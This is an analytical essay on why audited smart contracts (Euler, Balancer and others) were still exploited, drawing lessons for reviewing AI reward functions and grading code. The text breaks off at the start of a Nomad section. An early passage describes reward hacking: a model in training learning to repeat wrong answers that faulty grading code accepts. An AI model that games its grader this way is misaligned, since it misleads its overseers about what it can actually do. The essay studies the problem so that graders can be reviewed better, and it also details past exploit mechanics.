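# Audited code that was exploited anyway, and what it suggests about reviewing AI reward functions

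## What a security audit checks and what it leaves out

A security audit is a paid review of a fixed version of some code by outside specialists, who produce a written report. Companies and public bodies buy audits for code whose failure would do serious harm, such as programs that hold customers' money, encryption routines and voting systems. Audits catch many errors before anyone can exploit them. But reviewers have passed code that thieves then used to steal money, in some cases more than a hundred million dollars, and code in which someone found a critical flaw years later. How much such a case counts against auditing depends on which files the reviewers had agreed to read, how long they had, and what the client did with their findings.

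Smart contracts and cryptographic libraries recur in these cases. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves funds by its own rules. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. A contract's owners usually cannot change it once it is live, and nobody can reverse a payment the contract has made. A financial service made of one or more smart contracts is called a protocol. A cryptographic library is a collection of routines for jobs such as encrypting data and checking signatures. Other programmers use the library instead of writing their own routines, so an error in it can affect every program that relies on it.

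In AI training, a reward function is the rule that turns the outcome of a task into a score, which training pushes the model to raise. Grading code is the program that determines whether the model's answer or action counts as a success. On a programming exercise, the grading code would run the model's program against a set of tests and pass the result to the reward function, which might simply give one point for a working program and nothing otherwise.

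An AI model in training attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the grading code accepts a wrong answer, the model may happen to give that answer in one attempt and then learn to repeat it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. One obvious remedy is to have outsiders review the grading code before training begins. Smart contracts are a limited comparison, since a model is not a thief, but they offer an unusually open record of what outside review catches. The code is often public, many of the audit reports are too, and thefts appear on a ledger that anyone can read.

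### One audit from start to finish

In early 2025 the lending protocol Euler hired the audit firm ChainSecurity to review a new product, EulerSwap. EulerSwap is an automated market maker, a program that trades one token for another at a price set by a formula. Unusually, it borrows part of what it pays out from Euler's own lending pools, which Euler calls vaults. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the EulerSwap Smart Contracts* (2025) documents the review from the first delivery of code to Euler's last reply.

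An audit starts with a specific version of the code and a scope, which is the set of files, versions and questions the reviewers agree to cover. Euler delivered its code on 19 February, and the report identifies that version by its commit hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The scope was five files, made up of two working contracts and three short descriptions of interfaces. It excluded third-party libraries, Euler's vaults, the connector that links them, the tests, and the scripts that would put the contracts on the blockchain. The reviewers assumed that the outside components "always work correctly and according to specification", which is a large assumption for a program that borrows from those vaults. They also assumed that the owner of a pool would not rearrange its debts and balances while the pool was running. Assumptions like these are unavoidable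 because no audit can cover everything the code interacts with, but a depositor who sees only the word "audited" will not know about them.

The reviewers then read and test the code. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. Auditors first read the code for errors and check that it does what its designers intended. They run tools that scan the code without executing it, then execute it in a controlled setting to see how it behaves. They also examine the economics, for instance whether a lending protocol requires enough collateral to survive defaults. This takes weeks and sometimes months, and the fee generally does not depend on the result. Auditors need no licence, and there is no universally accepted standard for their work.

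The client also sets the time. An audit is time-boxed, meaning it stops after an agreed number of days or weeks, whatever the reviewers have found by then. The agreed time can be short. Secfault Security (2026) spent eight person-days between 26 May and 9 June 2026 reviewing parts of Bare, a JavaScript runtime that the firm called critical to the security of its client, Tether. That total includes checking the repairs and writing the report.

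ChainSecurity rated the severity of each EulerSwap finding by combining how likely someone is to trigger the flaw with how much damage would follow. A finding that is high on both counts is critical. A flaw that could do great damage but that nobody seems likely to trigger is rated medium, the same as a minor flaw that someone is likely to trigger. The ratings therefore depend partly on predictions of what attackers will think of, which can be wrong.

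The reviewers reported one medium finding, nine low findings and none rated high or critical. The medium one would have let an outsider make other people's trades fail at almost no cost. Euler corrected the code for that and for five of the low findings. For another low finding, it changed the specification, which states what the code must do. It deleted a function that could miscalculate a pool's starting reserves and left that calculation to the operator setting up the pool. Euler acknowledged that the operator could still get it wrong.

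Euler acknowledged the remaining three low-severity findings but did not fix them. In one, rounding could cost the pool a tiny amount on each deposit or withdrawal, and the gap between its internal accounts and its real balance would grow over time. Euler replied, "I don't really see this causing an issue in practice." It promised to look into fixes for the other two, which were new mistakes in the second version of the code, dated 5 March. That version, labelled as the one with fixes, repaired earlier errors but also added logic for estimating the largest trade a pool could serve. ChainSecurity caught the new mistakes only because its job included reading the code again.

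Not every client buys the second review, which checks the repairs. According to Trail of Bits' *Anatomy of a report*, other firms sell it separately or leave it out, though Trail of Bits is an auditor describing its competitors.

ChainSecurity's report, dated 31 March 2025, is public. Most audit reports are, but Landsman and colleagues note that some stay private, especially those for smaller protocols. In its covering letter to Euler, ChainSecurity warns that "security audits are time-boxed and cannot uncover all vulnerabilities". It later adds that even a review with no findings does not guarantee a secure system.

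### Penetration tests, bug bounties and proofs

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a running system within agreed limits. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes testers "typically working under specific constraints" who try to defeat a system's security features. They may have the source code and design documents, or only what an outsider could see. Like auditors, they usually work for a fee and to a deadline, but their evidence is different. A break-in proves that a way in exists, while a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not get in during the time they had. Firms use the terms loosely. Secfault Security's report on Bare has "pentest" in its title but calls the job a code audit in the text.

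A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw, with the amount usually depending on the flaw's severity. Hunters can work on the live system for as long as they like, but they aren't paid for their time. Protocols tend to use audits before launch and bounties after it. In Landsman and colleagues' data, hired firms did over 91% of the reviews before launch, and bounty hunters did 77% of those after it.

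Some bounties are open only to vetted researchers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lets federal departments run bounties of this kind, which close when the prize money or the testing period runs out (CISA, 2024). More than 500 researchers joined its three-phase pilot at the Department of Homeland Security between December 2021 and February 2023. They found flaws that traditional testing had missed, including one that might have let outsiders send email from the department's addresses.

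Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that code satisfies a written specification. It requires more access than the other methods because the provers need the full source code and a specification precise enough for a computer to process. It also has no natural time limit, because an unfinished proof does not establish the theorem. The client or a research funder pays for the labour, not for each flaw found. A well-known example of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs separate. The seL4 project says its proofs rule out classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

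The seL4 proofs rest on assumptions, and users may expect things of the kernel that no proved property covers. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists low-level parts that may still contain faults, including handwritten assembly code and the code that starts the machine. People review those parts by hand, so some of the assurance still depends on careful reading, and reviewers can overlook something.

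### The attacker's advantage

A reviewer has to find every serious flaw in the audit's scope before time runs out, while an attacker needs only one, inside or outside the scope, and has no deadline. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* notes that organisations also avoid tests that might disrupt their systems, a restriction that attackers ignore.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson uses a numerical example to show the imbalance between attackers and defenders. He imagines that a product like Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds far more, but has probably still missed the attacker's bug. Anderson says the defender would find 100,000 bugs, and so have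 a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. The rates in his example actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his argument stronger.

However, this calculation depends heavily on the system's size. One possible solution Anderson lists is making the security-critical part small enough for people to find its bugs. EulerSwap's five files are much closer to that than the 35 million lines of Windows 2000. When reviewers miss something in a program that small, the number of bugs is a poor explanation, and it makes more sense to look for a wrong assumption or a badly chosen audit scope.

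Gaynor raises another objection in *The worst truism in information security*. Defenders can monitor a system and respond to intrusions, in which case the attacker is the one who can't make a single mistake. That seems right for a company network, where an intruder may have to move around for some time before doing any damage. Monitoring helps less with a smart contract. Landsman and colleagues point out that blockchain transactions are irreversible and that victims rarely recover their money, so detecting a theft after it happens is of limited use.

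Testing has limits even when nobody is attacking. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, makes an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, which can all be tested. In practice the set also has to be small, and a single trade amount in EulerSwap can take 2^112 values. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish a program's correctness without looking at its structure. That is a good argument for reading code as well as testing it, though readers can miss bugs too.

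### What people mean when they say an audit failed

The word "failure" covers at least four outcomes. One is a flaw that someone exploited to cause harm, which is the kind that makes the news. Another is a flaw that a defender found later and repaired in time, which may have been just as serious and just as clear a miss by the reviewers. Whether an attacker or a defender finds a flaw first is partly luck, so a count of thefts alone will understate what audits miss.

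A flaw that reviewers report but the client does not fix, like the rounding error in EulerSwap, is different from one the reviewers missed. If a reported flaw later costs someone money, the client's decision let it through. The reviewers may still share the blame if they rated it too low, since a client with limited time will reasonably address the flaws rated most severe first.

The fourth outcome is a flaw in code outside the audit's scope. Suppose a thief had emptied an EulerSwap pool through an error in Euler's vaults. Newspapers could truthfully have called EulerSwap audited, and ChainSecurity could have pointed out that its report excluded the vaults. Whoever decided that nobody needed to review the two together would have been at fault, or whoever had reviewed the vaults earlier, if anyone had.

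A thief can exploit a flaw that reviewers reported, or one they never agreed to look for, as easily as one they missed. Judging the reviewers therefore requires knowing whether the flaw was in the version and files they agreed to read, and whether they reported it. The distinction matters less to depositors, who lose the same money either way.

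## Euler Finance, 2023: an audited repair that cost $197 million

On 13 March 2023, two years before the EulerSwap review, a thief took about $197 million from the first version of Euler's lending protocol. Six firms had audited the protocol, but only one had reviewed the function that the thief exploited. Euler had added that function later to repair a much smaller flaw.

### Collateral, debt and the missing check

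Borrowers on Euler first had to deposit tokens as collateral. Borrowers on lending protocols are usually anonymous and can't be sued if they disappear, so the collateral is all that secures the loan. An account is solvent while its collateral is worth more than its debt. Protocols normally require a margin between the two because prices move. When an account falls below that margin, other users can liquidate it, taking on some of its debt and receiving its collateral at a discount.

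A fall in prices can make an account insolvent without the borrower doing anything, and liquidation exists for that case. The borrower's own actions are easier to control because the protocol can block them. Euler used a solvency check, which cancels a transaction if it would leave the account unable to cover its debt. Jon Stephens, who runs the audit firm Veridise, notes that Euler's other functions for moving funds, such as withdrawals and transfers, all ended with this check.

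If the owner of an account with collateral of 100 and debt of 90 tried to withdraw 20, the solvency check would cancel the withdrawal, because it would leave only 80 against the debt of 90. In July 2022 Euler added a function called donateToReserves, which let users give collateral to the protocol's reserves, the fund that covers bad loans. Donating 20 would also leave the owner with 80 against 90, but the donation would go through because this function had no solvency check. Euler's liquidation rules made it profitable for someone to give their own account more debt than collateral.

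### A repair for a smaller flaw

Euler Finance (2024), a long account by one of the protocol's founders, gives a more mundane explanation for donateToReserves than those suggested on social media after the theft. The function let users give money away, which seems odd for a lending protocol. Some people took it for a vanity feature that nobody had audited, and others suspected a deliberate back door.

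The original code had a "first depositor" flaw. When Euler opened a market for a new token, an internal exchange rate had no proper starting value until somebody made a deposit. An attacker who acted just before the first depositor could set the rate and steal the deposit. Every auditor had missed this until a bounty hunter reported it through the bounty platform Immunefi, almost a year before the $197 million theft. Euler thought the likely losses were minimal, but it still had to fix the flaw.

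The developers' solution worked for all new markets but not for some existing ones. They added donateToReserves so that the exchange rate in those markets could also be corrected. Euler sent the repair to its most recent auditor, Sherlock, and then put the upgrade to a vote of its token holders. The upgrade was live by July 2022.

A reviewer will naturally ask whether a repair fixes the reported flaw, and this one did. Checking whether it also creates a new flaw means looking much more widely, because the answer can depend on code that nobody has changed. Stephens points out that when a protocol updates its code, the client usually pays an auditor to read the new function, while the older code that makes the function dangerous is often outside the scope. At Euler the new function lacked a check, and the rules for borrowing and liquidation made its absence worth exploiting. A reviewer who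 read only the changes could have noticed the missing check but would have had more trouble seeing why it mattered.

The second version of EulerSwap brought in new mistakes too, but there ChainSecurity caught them.

### Which of the six firms saw the function

According to DeFiSafety (2023), which rates protocols on their documentation and testing, Solidified finished its audit in May 2021, Halborn in June, Certora in October and Sherlock on 9 December, four days before the protocol launched. A fifth firm, ZK Labs, shared the first audit with Solidified, according to Euler Finance's *Euler smart contracts co-audited by Solidified and ZK Labs* (2021). All of these audits took place before donateToReserves existed. Certora reported three high-severity flaws, which Euler fixed, and Solidified warned that the protocol's unorthodox architecture could hide security risks.

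The sixth firm was Omniscia, whose audit of three contracts DeFiSafety dates to March 2022. After the theft, Omniscia published its own analysis. CryptoPotato reported the firm's statement that the function had not been in the scope of any of its audits and that another auditor had reviewed and approved it. According to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023), Omniscia had audited only Euler's integration with Chainlink, a service that supplies prices to smart contracts.

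That integration and donateToReserves were both part of a proposed package of upgrades called eIP-14. Two firms had therefore audited part of eIP-14, but only Sherlock had reviewed donateToReserves. Rekt's *Euler Finance*, published in the days after the theft, reports that Sherlock took responsibility for missing the flaw in its review.

Sherlock's reviewers had the right version of the code and the right function, but they missed the flaw. The 2021 auditors are responsible only for the first depositor flaw, but a depositor who counted six audits could not easily have known that only one covered this function.

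### An auditor with its own money at risk

Sherlock also insured Euler. Euler Finance's *Euler Partners with Sherlock for Decentralized Exploit Protection* announced $10 million of cover and a $1 million bug bounty. An ordinary auditor's fee doesn't depend on whether the code turns out to be safe, so it seems sensible to make the auditor pay for thefts. Euler's founder thought the arrangement gave Sherlock a strong incentive to get the review right.

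By the time of the theft, the cover was worth up to $7 million, and a policy limit tied to the size of Sherlock's insurance pool reduced it further. Sherlock agreed to pay $4.5 million, about 2% of what the thief took, and The Block reported the next day that Sherlock had already paid $3.3 million. Sherlock said that no crypto auditor had paid back millions for a missed flaw before.

How much this tells us about incentives depends on who stood to lose. Sherlock's cover came from capital that outside investors, called stakers, put up in return for a yield, so the people reading the code were not necessarily the people whose money was at risk. But Sherlock also had a strategy in July 2022 for earning a return on its staking pool through Euler, according to its post-mortem of a separate flaw. It had two reasons to want the protocol to be safe, and it still approved the upgrade. One case can't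 show that insurance has no effect on how carefully auditors work, but in this one a bigger stake would have helped only if it had led someone to ask what a borrower could do with a donation.

The bounty didn't reveal the flaw either. For about eight months anyone could have read the function on the public blockchain and claimed up to $1 million. The same bounty programme had brought in the first depositor flaw, so skilled people were reading Euler's code, at least before the upgrade. Nobody has established how many of them looked at donateToReserves afterwards, and an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety if few people tried to claim it. (A later section covers what bounties achieve on average.)

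The person who found the flaw seems to have been a beginner. When Euler's founder asked him during the negotiations why he hadn't claimed the bounty, the thief said he hadn't really considered it, wasn't experienced enough to know his options, and wasn't sure until the last minute that the attack would work. *How Euler overcame 'fragilities' and came back from a $200m hack* (DL News, 2025) describes a later interview with a 20-year-old Argentinian who said he was the hacker. He said he had reviewed about 20 projects before Euler and wanted to prove to himself that he could exploit one.

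If that is true, it fits Anderson's argument about attackers rather well, since the thief could keep trying projects until he found one he could exploit. It also suggests that a larger bounty might not have changed his mind, though it could have attracted someone else first.

### A rule that must hold after every action

Euler's founder says it is easy to understand in retrospect how reviewers overlooked the one missing line, since donating yourself into insolvency is "something that an ordinary user should never want to do". Sherlock's audit before launch had also focused on normal use, finding no critical issues that would cause an unexpected loss of funds "for reasonable usage of the Euler protocol".

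This is a convincing account of how people read code, but a much weaker defence of a security audit, because the client is paying for someone to consider unreasonable usage. The tests had the same gap. Hacken, another audit firm, found that Euler had not tested what happened when someone donated after borrowing, or checked the health of the account after a donation. DeFiSafety had recorded test coverage of 98%, but coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run, not whether any code is missing.

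In *You're writing require statements wrong* (2023), the crypto investment firm Nascent replies to Euler's explanation, arguing that the developers and the auditors "forgot the core invariant of lending markets". An invariant is a rule that must hold after every action. Trail of Bits' *The call for invariant-driven development* (2025) distinguishes rules about a single function from rules about the whole system. A rule about a single function might be that the interest owed on a loan never falls over time. Solvency is a rule about the whole system, requiring that no action by a user leave an account unable to cover its debt.

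Stephens recommends listing every function that can change a balance and confirming that each one checks solvency before it finishes. A reviewer who follows this rule doesn't have to imagine why anyone would make a ruinous donation. A donation reduces the donor's balance, so it goes on the list however harmless it sounds. Veridise encoded the rule in a scanning tool and ran it on the relevant Euler contract, where it flagged only donateToReserves. Veridise sells this kind of work and already knew which function was at fault, so the test is not a fair measure of what the tool would have found in 2022. Still, the rule applies to lending in general, and someone could have written it without knowing about this theft.

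The developer anajuliabit (2023) found in *Euler Incident POC* that a file in Euler's own documentation listed the rule that no action should leave an account's risk-adjusted debts above its risk-adjusted assets. The program meant for checking such rules had no test for this one. Assuming the file predates the theft, the developers knew the rule but relied on people to remember it each time they added a function.

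Nascent proposes that individual functions no longer be responsible for checking solvency. Its example is SoloMargin, an older lending contract from the exchange dYdX. A user of SoloMargin could deposit, borrow, trade and liquidate in any order within one transaction, and at the end the contract checked every account the user had affected. A new kind of action would go through the same final check, even if its author had never thought about solvency.

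Blockchains charge users for computation, and developers complain that extra checks waste money. Nascent answers that the contract has usually already loaded the data it needs, so the added cost is small. Trail of Bits is more cautious about putting every rule into the live program, because some rules need too much computation and a check can itself contain a flaw. In its audit of the exchange Uniswap V3, Trail of Bits found a broken check that could have let a malicious user drain any of its pools.

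Developers can also test a rule before launch, for example by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of random inputs to find a case that breaks the rule. Formal verification can go further and prove that no such case exists, within the assumptions of the proof. Euler used both for its second version. Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* puts the security budget at roughly $4 million and describes a proof by Certora about the health of accounts. *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, a Certora presentation by Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, quotes a statement that this approach "would have prevented the Euler v1 vulnerability".

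Whether a proof would have ruled out the donation used in the attack depends on the exact rule being proved. The presentation describes a proof that accounts stay healthy under all conditions, which would have ruled it out. In *Securing Euler*, the rule is that an account's health should not change unless its balances or the prices of its assets do. A donation changes a balance, so this rule alone would have allowed it. The difference may just be loose wording in a blog post, but a proved property can be too weak to prevent a theft, as happened at Balancer in 2025.

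### The return of the funds

Euler's users were unusually lucky. The thief sent back 3,000 ether (about $5.3 million) on 18 March and another 51,000 (about $90 million) a week later. On 28 March he apologised in a public message on the blockchain, saying he had "messed with others' money, others' jobs, others' lives". He made the last large repayments on 3 April.

The attacker had sent some of the money to a service that hides where funds come from, and some to an address that the US Treasury attributes to North Korean hackers. But Euler recovered about $240 million, more than the stolen funds were worth when he took them, because he had converted most of them to ether and its price had risen. Euler had offered $1 million for information leading to his arrest, and its founder credits the recovery to a pressure campaign whose methods he won't disclose. The recovery did not make the protocol's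 reviews any better, and a more experienced thief would probably have kept the money.

Euler needed one more smart contract to pay users their share. Zellic's *Euler* (2023) describes an audit of that contract on 10 and 11 April, which produced two informational findings and nothing more serious.

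## Balancer, 2025: a rounding error that reviewers had flagged elsewhere in the code

On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error to take more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange built from smart contracts. Unlike Euler's reviewers, who had not noticed the flaw there, one of Balancer's auditors had reported the same error in another part of the code four years earlier, but could not tell whether anyone could profit from it. Another firm had since used software to prove that the pools the attacker emptied were solvent.

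### Why one unit can matter

Like EulerSwap, Balancer sets its prices by a formula. Customers trade with a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two or more tokens. Depositors supply those tokens and earn fees. They also receive pool tokens, each of which represents a share of the pool's holdings. If a pool has issued 1,000 pool tokens and holds 1,000 coins, each pool token is worth one coin.

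Smart contracts of this kind calculate in whole numbers. They count each token in very small units, as a bank might count in pennies, so they have to round any fraction of a unit. The usual rule is to round in the pool's favour, so that a customer pays one unit too many and never one too few.

An error of one unit is a ten-millionth of one per cent of a balance of a billion units, but 11% of a balance of nine. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give an example using an exchange rate of about 1.058. Seventeen units at that rate should become 17.99, but a program that rounds down records 17, which is 5.5% too low. With 17 million units, it still loses less than one unit, out of almost 18 million.

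Stealing a single unit gains an attacker almost nothing, but Balancer's pools also used the rounded figures to price their own pool tokens. Enough errors in the same direction could price those tokens far below the value of their claim on the pool's assets.

### How the error got into the code

Before pricing a trade, Balancer's code converted the amounts to a common scale, and it always rounded the result down. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that when a customer asked to receive an exact amount, the pool treated that amount as slightly smaller than it was and charged too little.

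The developers knew that the right direction to round depended on the trade. In a comment beside the function, they wrote that they expected the impact to be "minimal", and that there would be no rounding error at all unless someone changed how the program calculated its scaling factor. The program multiplied each amount by this factor, which at the time only adjusted for tokens with different numbers of decimal places, so it was always a power of ten and multiplying by it never left a fraction.

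On 16 July 2021, the developers added exchange rates to the scaling factor for one type of pool, and multiplying by a rate such as 1.058 does leave fractions. They made the same change for Linear Pools on 1 September and for the Stable Phantom Pool on 20 September. The Stable Phantom Pool, later renamed the Composable Stable Pool, was the main target of the 2025 theft. Nobody changed the rounding to account for the fractions. Brener and colleagues add that a later version of the comment omitted the warning. As with Euler's solvency rule, safety depended on developers remembering a condition that the program did not enforce.

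The rounding would have done little harm by itself. But customers could combine many trades in one transaction and settle only at the end, and in these pools they could also trade the pool's own tokens. Together, these features let someone briefly reduce a pool's balances to almost nothing without putting up the money. Each feature had an ordinary purpose, and a reviewer had to consider them all together to see the danger.

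### How much the attackers took

On the day of the theft, Bloomberg reported a loss of just over $100 million in *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) and also cited an estimate of $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. Two days later, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu counted $128.64 million across six blockchains in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (2025).

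Rekt's *Balancer* could trace only about $111 million to the main attacker, and suggests that the rest may come from copycats and unreported losses on smaller blockchains. The attacker's program was on a public ledger where anyone could read it, so the first copycat was able to strike 53 minutes after the original attack. Other exchanges had copied Balancer's code, which was free to reuse, and 27 of these copies contained the same error. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) includes losses from the copies in its total of more than $125 million.

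Sources also differ in how they count recovered money. One of the copies ran on a blockchain called Berachain, whose operators halted the chain and recovered $12.86 million. Rekt counts that sum as both stolen and recovered. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* gives Balancer's final figures as $121.1 million stolen and $45.7 million protected or recovered. The $45.7 million seems to include $19.3 million in pools that Balancer froze before anyone could rob them, so the $121.1 million may not all have been stolen.

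### Five reviews in 2021 and 2022

The general danger was known before any of this code existed. OpenZeppelin's *Balancer Contracts Audit* covers the exchange's first version and includes a low-severity finding that rounding did not always favour the pool. The errors would normally be too small to exploit, but in an extreme case where each token was worth $1 million, an attacker who gained an extra 0.000004 of a token would make $4 per trade, and bots might repeat the trade until the pool was empty. The auditors advised Balancer to make every rounding error favour the pool, so that nobody would need to worry about attackers splitting or batching their transactions.

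OpenZeppelin reviewed the second version of Balancer between 8 February and 15 March 2021. The review covered the function that always rounded down and the feature for combining trades. The scaling factor was still a power of ten in the pools it reviewed, so the rounding was harmless.

Trail of Bits reviewed the code in April, also before the change. It used its fuzzing tool, Echidna, to find several similar rounding errors and added an appendix on managing rounding throughout the code, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*.

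OpenZeppelin returned on 23 August to review changes to an older type of pool. The developers added the Linear Pool to the same repository nine days into that audit, and what became the Composable Stable Pool ten days after it ended. Neither was in OpenZeppelin's scope. Brener and colleagues emphasize this, and they are right, going by the published dates.

In October 2021 Trail of Bits reviewed Balancer's Linear Pools and reported a rounding problem in the pools' use of Stable Math, Balancer's library of pricing formulas. It gave the finding, TOB-BALANCER-004, "undetermined severity" because the reviewers could not tell whether anyone could exploit the rounding in those pools as Balancer had configured them. They recommended extensive testing on random inputs to check the direction of every rounding operation. Trail of Bits now says that the 2025 attacker exploited the same vulnerability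 in the Composable Stable Pools.

Trail of Bits describes the October job as a review of Linear Pools, but Balancer's list of audits gives the scope as "Linear Pool, Stable Phantom Pool". If Balancer's list is right, the firm was also reviewing an early form of the pools that the attacker later drained, which would make the missed connection harder to excuse.

Trail of Bits reviewed the Composable Stable Pools under their new name in September 2022, with the Stable Math library explicitly out of scope. That exclusion partly explains why the review missed the flaw, because the harm came from what the library's formulas did with the rounded numbers, and reviewers would have struggled to see it without examining those formulas. But the faulty rounding itself happened in the conversion step, before the formulas ran, and the changed scaling factor was in the pool's own contract.

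### A true proof of too weak a property

Certora examined the same pools from 21 June to 23 September 2022, using its verification software, and two of its researchers also read the code by hand. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reports that the contracts were correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Certora and Balancer had written. A depositor might easily have read that as proof that the pools were safe.

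Certora had mainly proved that the pool tokens in users' accounts could never total more than the pool had issued, and that nobody could create new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets. Certora calls this solvency, though it differs from Euler's rule that each borrower must be able to cover their debt.

Suppose a thief uses rounding errors to take 600 coins from the pool with 1,000 coins and 1,000 pool tokens. The depositors still have 1,000 pool tokens between them, exactly the number the pool issued, and nobody has created new ones. Both proved rules still hold, but each pool token is now worth 0.4 coins instead of 1.

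The proof was correct, and the theft did not contradict it. Certora's rules did not limit what a customer could gain from a single trade or from a long series of them. After the theft the firm named two further rules that it says would have caught the flaw:

- Swapping one token for another and then swapping back must never leave the customer with more than they started with.
- No action by a user may reduce the value of a pool token.

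The 600 missing coins in the example violate the second rule immediately. Neither rule depends on foreseeing the attack, and the same is true of the solvency rule at Euler.

Certora may not have been able to check them properly in 2022. It had replaced the Stable Math functions with simpler stand-ins to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. Even the right rule might therefore have passed if the software had checked it against the simplified arithmetic. Certora later proved the swap-and-swap-back rule for Balancer's third version, but only for a simplified pool, because the full calculations were still too complex for its software. It argues that even a simplified model is useful here, since the software checks every possible value, including very small balances.

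So both firms that reviewed the Composable Stable Pools in 2022 set the pricing library aside to some extent, Trail of Bits through its scope and Certora through its stand-ins. Two reviews by different methods look like independent protection, but these had a gap in the same place. (Formally verified cryptographic code, the subject of a later section, has had flaws too.)

### What "undetermined" meant in practice

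Auditors rate findings from low to critical, but a finding of undetermined severity has no rating. It could be anything from harmless to catastrophic, and a client who addresses the most severe findings first may never reach it.

Trail of Bits explains why the severity of rounding errors is hard to rate. A one-unit error looks trivial when a testing tool first finds it, and it may become profitable only in a pool with particular settings and very little money. To show that the error is serious, a reviewer more or less has to invent the attack, and the attacker had four years to do that. Flaws are also much easier to find once someone is exploiting them. On the day of the theft, Certora identified the cause two and a quarter hours after noticing that something was wrong.

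Balancer could have fixed the rounding in new pools without knowing how serious the finding was. OpenZeppelin had already suggested the repair for the first version, and it would have cost customers an occasional extra unit. Trail of Bits now considers the simple rule of rounding in the pool's favour insufficient, because it can miss unusual cases in a long series of operations. That is a good reason to test further, but the simple repair was still worth making, because by Certora's diagnosis the drained pools broke even the simple rule.

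### Was rounding a minor threat in 2021?

Trail of Bits also argues that the industry did not consider rounding a significant risk in 2021. The largest thefts that year came from stolen keys, compromised websites and functions that let in unauthorized users. The firm says its team thought others were underestimating the risk of rounding, and that it reported a similar issue in its audit of the exchange Uniswap V3.

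This is a fair explanation of why nobody treated the finding as urgent in 2021, although OpenZeppelin had already described how such errors could empty a pool. It is much less convincing for later years, because in 2023 attackers used a rounding flaw to empty the lending protocol Hundred Finance. Attackers used the same flaw against several other protocols, including Sonne Finance in 2024.

Balancer also had a warning of its own on 11 August 2023, when a researcher using the name GothicShanon89238 reported a critical rounding error in one kind of Linear Pool. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* puts the money at risk at $242 million. Balancer paid the researcher $1 million, its largest bounty. Most customers withdrew in time, but some money remained, and someone exploited the error after Balancer announced it. DeFiSafety's *Balancer V2* (2023) records an early estimate of $580,000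 in losses.

None of the firms says that the August 2023 flaw was the one in TOB-BALANCER-004. But it was a rounding error in the type of pool the finding concerned, and it became dangerous in much the same way as the 2025 flaw, through trades on credit that almost emptied a pool. Anyone who reread the 2021 finding after August 2023 had good reason to think that its "undetermined" severity might be critical, and to check every other pool that rounded in the same way.

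After the audit ended in 2021, nobody was clearly responsible for rereading the code. Trail of Bits has since raised its standards, and says it would now rate as "Weak" the kind of arithmetic it rated "Moderate" in Balancer's Linear Pools in 2021. It doesn't mention going back to former clients whose code it had judged by the old standard. Balancer had more reason than anyone to look again, since it had the finding, the bounty report and live pools holding other people's money. The published accounts don't make clear what Balancer did about TOB-BALANCER-004 between the audit and the 2025 exploit.

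Because of the delay, Balancer also lost a means of defence. In August 2023 it could freeze version 5 of the Composable Stable Pools, but that power had expired by November 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the attack mainly affected version 5 pools. Balancer could still freeze the newer version 6 pools, and it protected the $19.3 million by doing so.

Spearbit (2024) reviewed Berachain's copy of the code a year before the theft and reported nothing above low severity. It advised Berachain to document every past problem that had affected Balancer, such as the August 2023 flaw, and make sure that the copy dealt with each one. This was sensible advice, but a list of past incidents can't include a flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

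### Accounts from firms with something to lose

Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from what the reviewing firms wrote within four days of the theft. Each firm recommends something it sells or makes. OpenZeppelin wants protocols to keep a long-term security partner, Trail of Bits recommends testing on random inputs and points readers to its own tools, and Certora recommends rules that it says it routinely proves for other clients. Certora was also working for Balancer at the time. In a proposal to Balancer's token holders on how to distribute the rescued funds, Xeonus and 0xDanko mention an "existing service relationship" under which Certora helped move about $4.1 million out of pools that attackers had not yet reached.

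The commercial interest doesn't make the accounts false, and both firms disclosed things that reflect badly on them. Trail of Bits volunteered that it had reported the flaw without recognising how serious it was, and Certora published the rules it had failed to check. The dates and scopes are the most reliable part because anyone can compare them with the audit reports and the code's public history. The claim about what the industry believed in 2021 is harder to check, and it also does the most to excuse the auditors.

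## Nomad, 2022, and Cetus, 2025: an upgrade and a shared library

Customers depend on all the code that developers deploy to the blockchain, including code that no auditor has read. The developers of Nomad, a bridge that lost about $190 million in August 2022, changed its code after the audit had begun. Cetus, an exchange, lost about $220 million in May 2025 through a flaw in a mathematics library that was outside the scope of at least one of its audits.

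### How Nomad came to accept unproved messages

Nomad was a bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. A token can't leave the blockchain that records it, so a bridge locks it in a smart contract there and issues a substitute on the other blockchain. To get the original back, the customer gives up the substitute, and the contract receives a message requesting the original's release. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* points out that this leaves a lot of money inside one complex contract, which attracts thieves.

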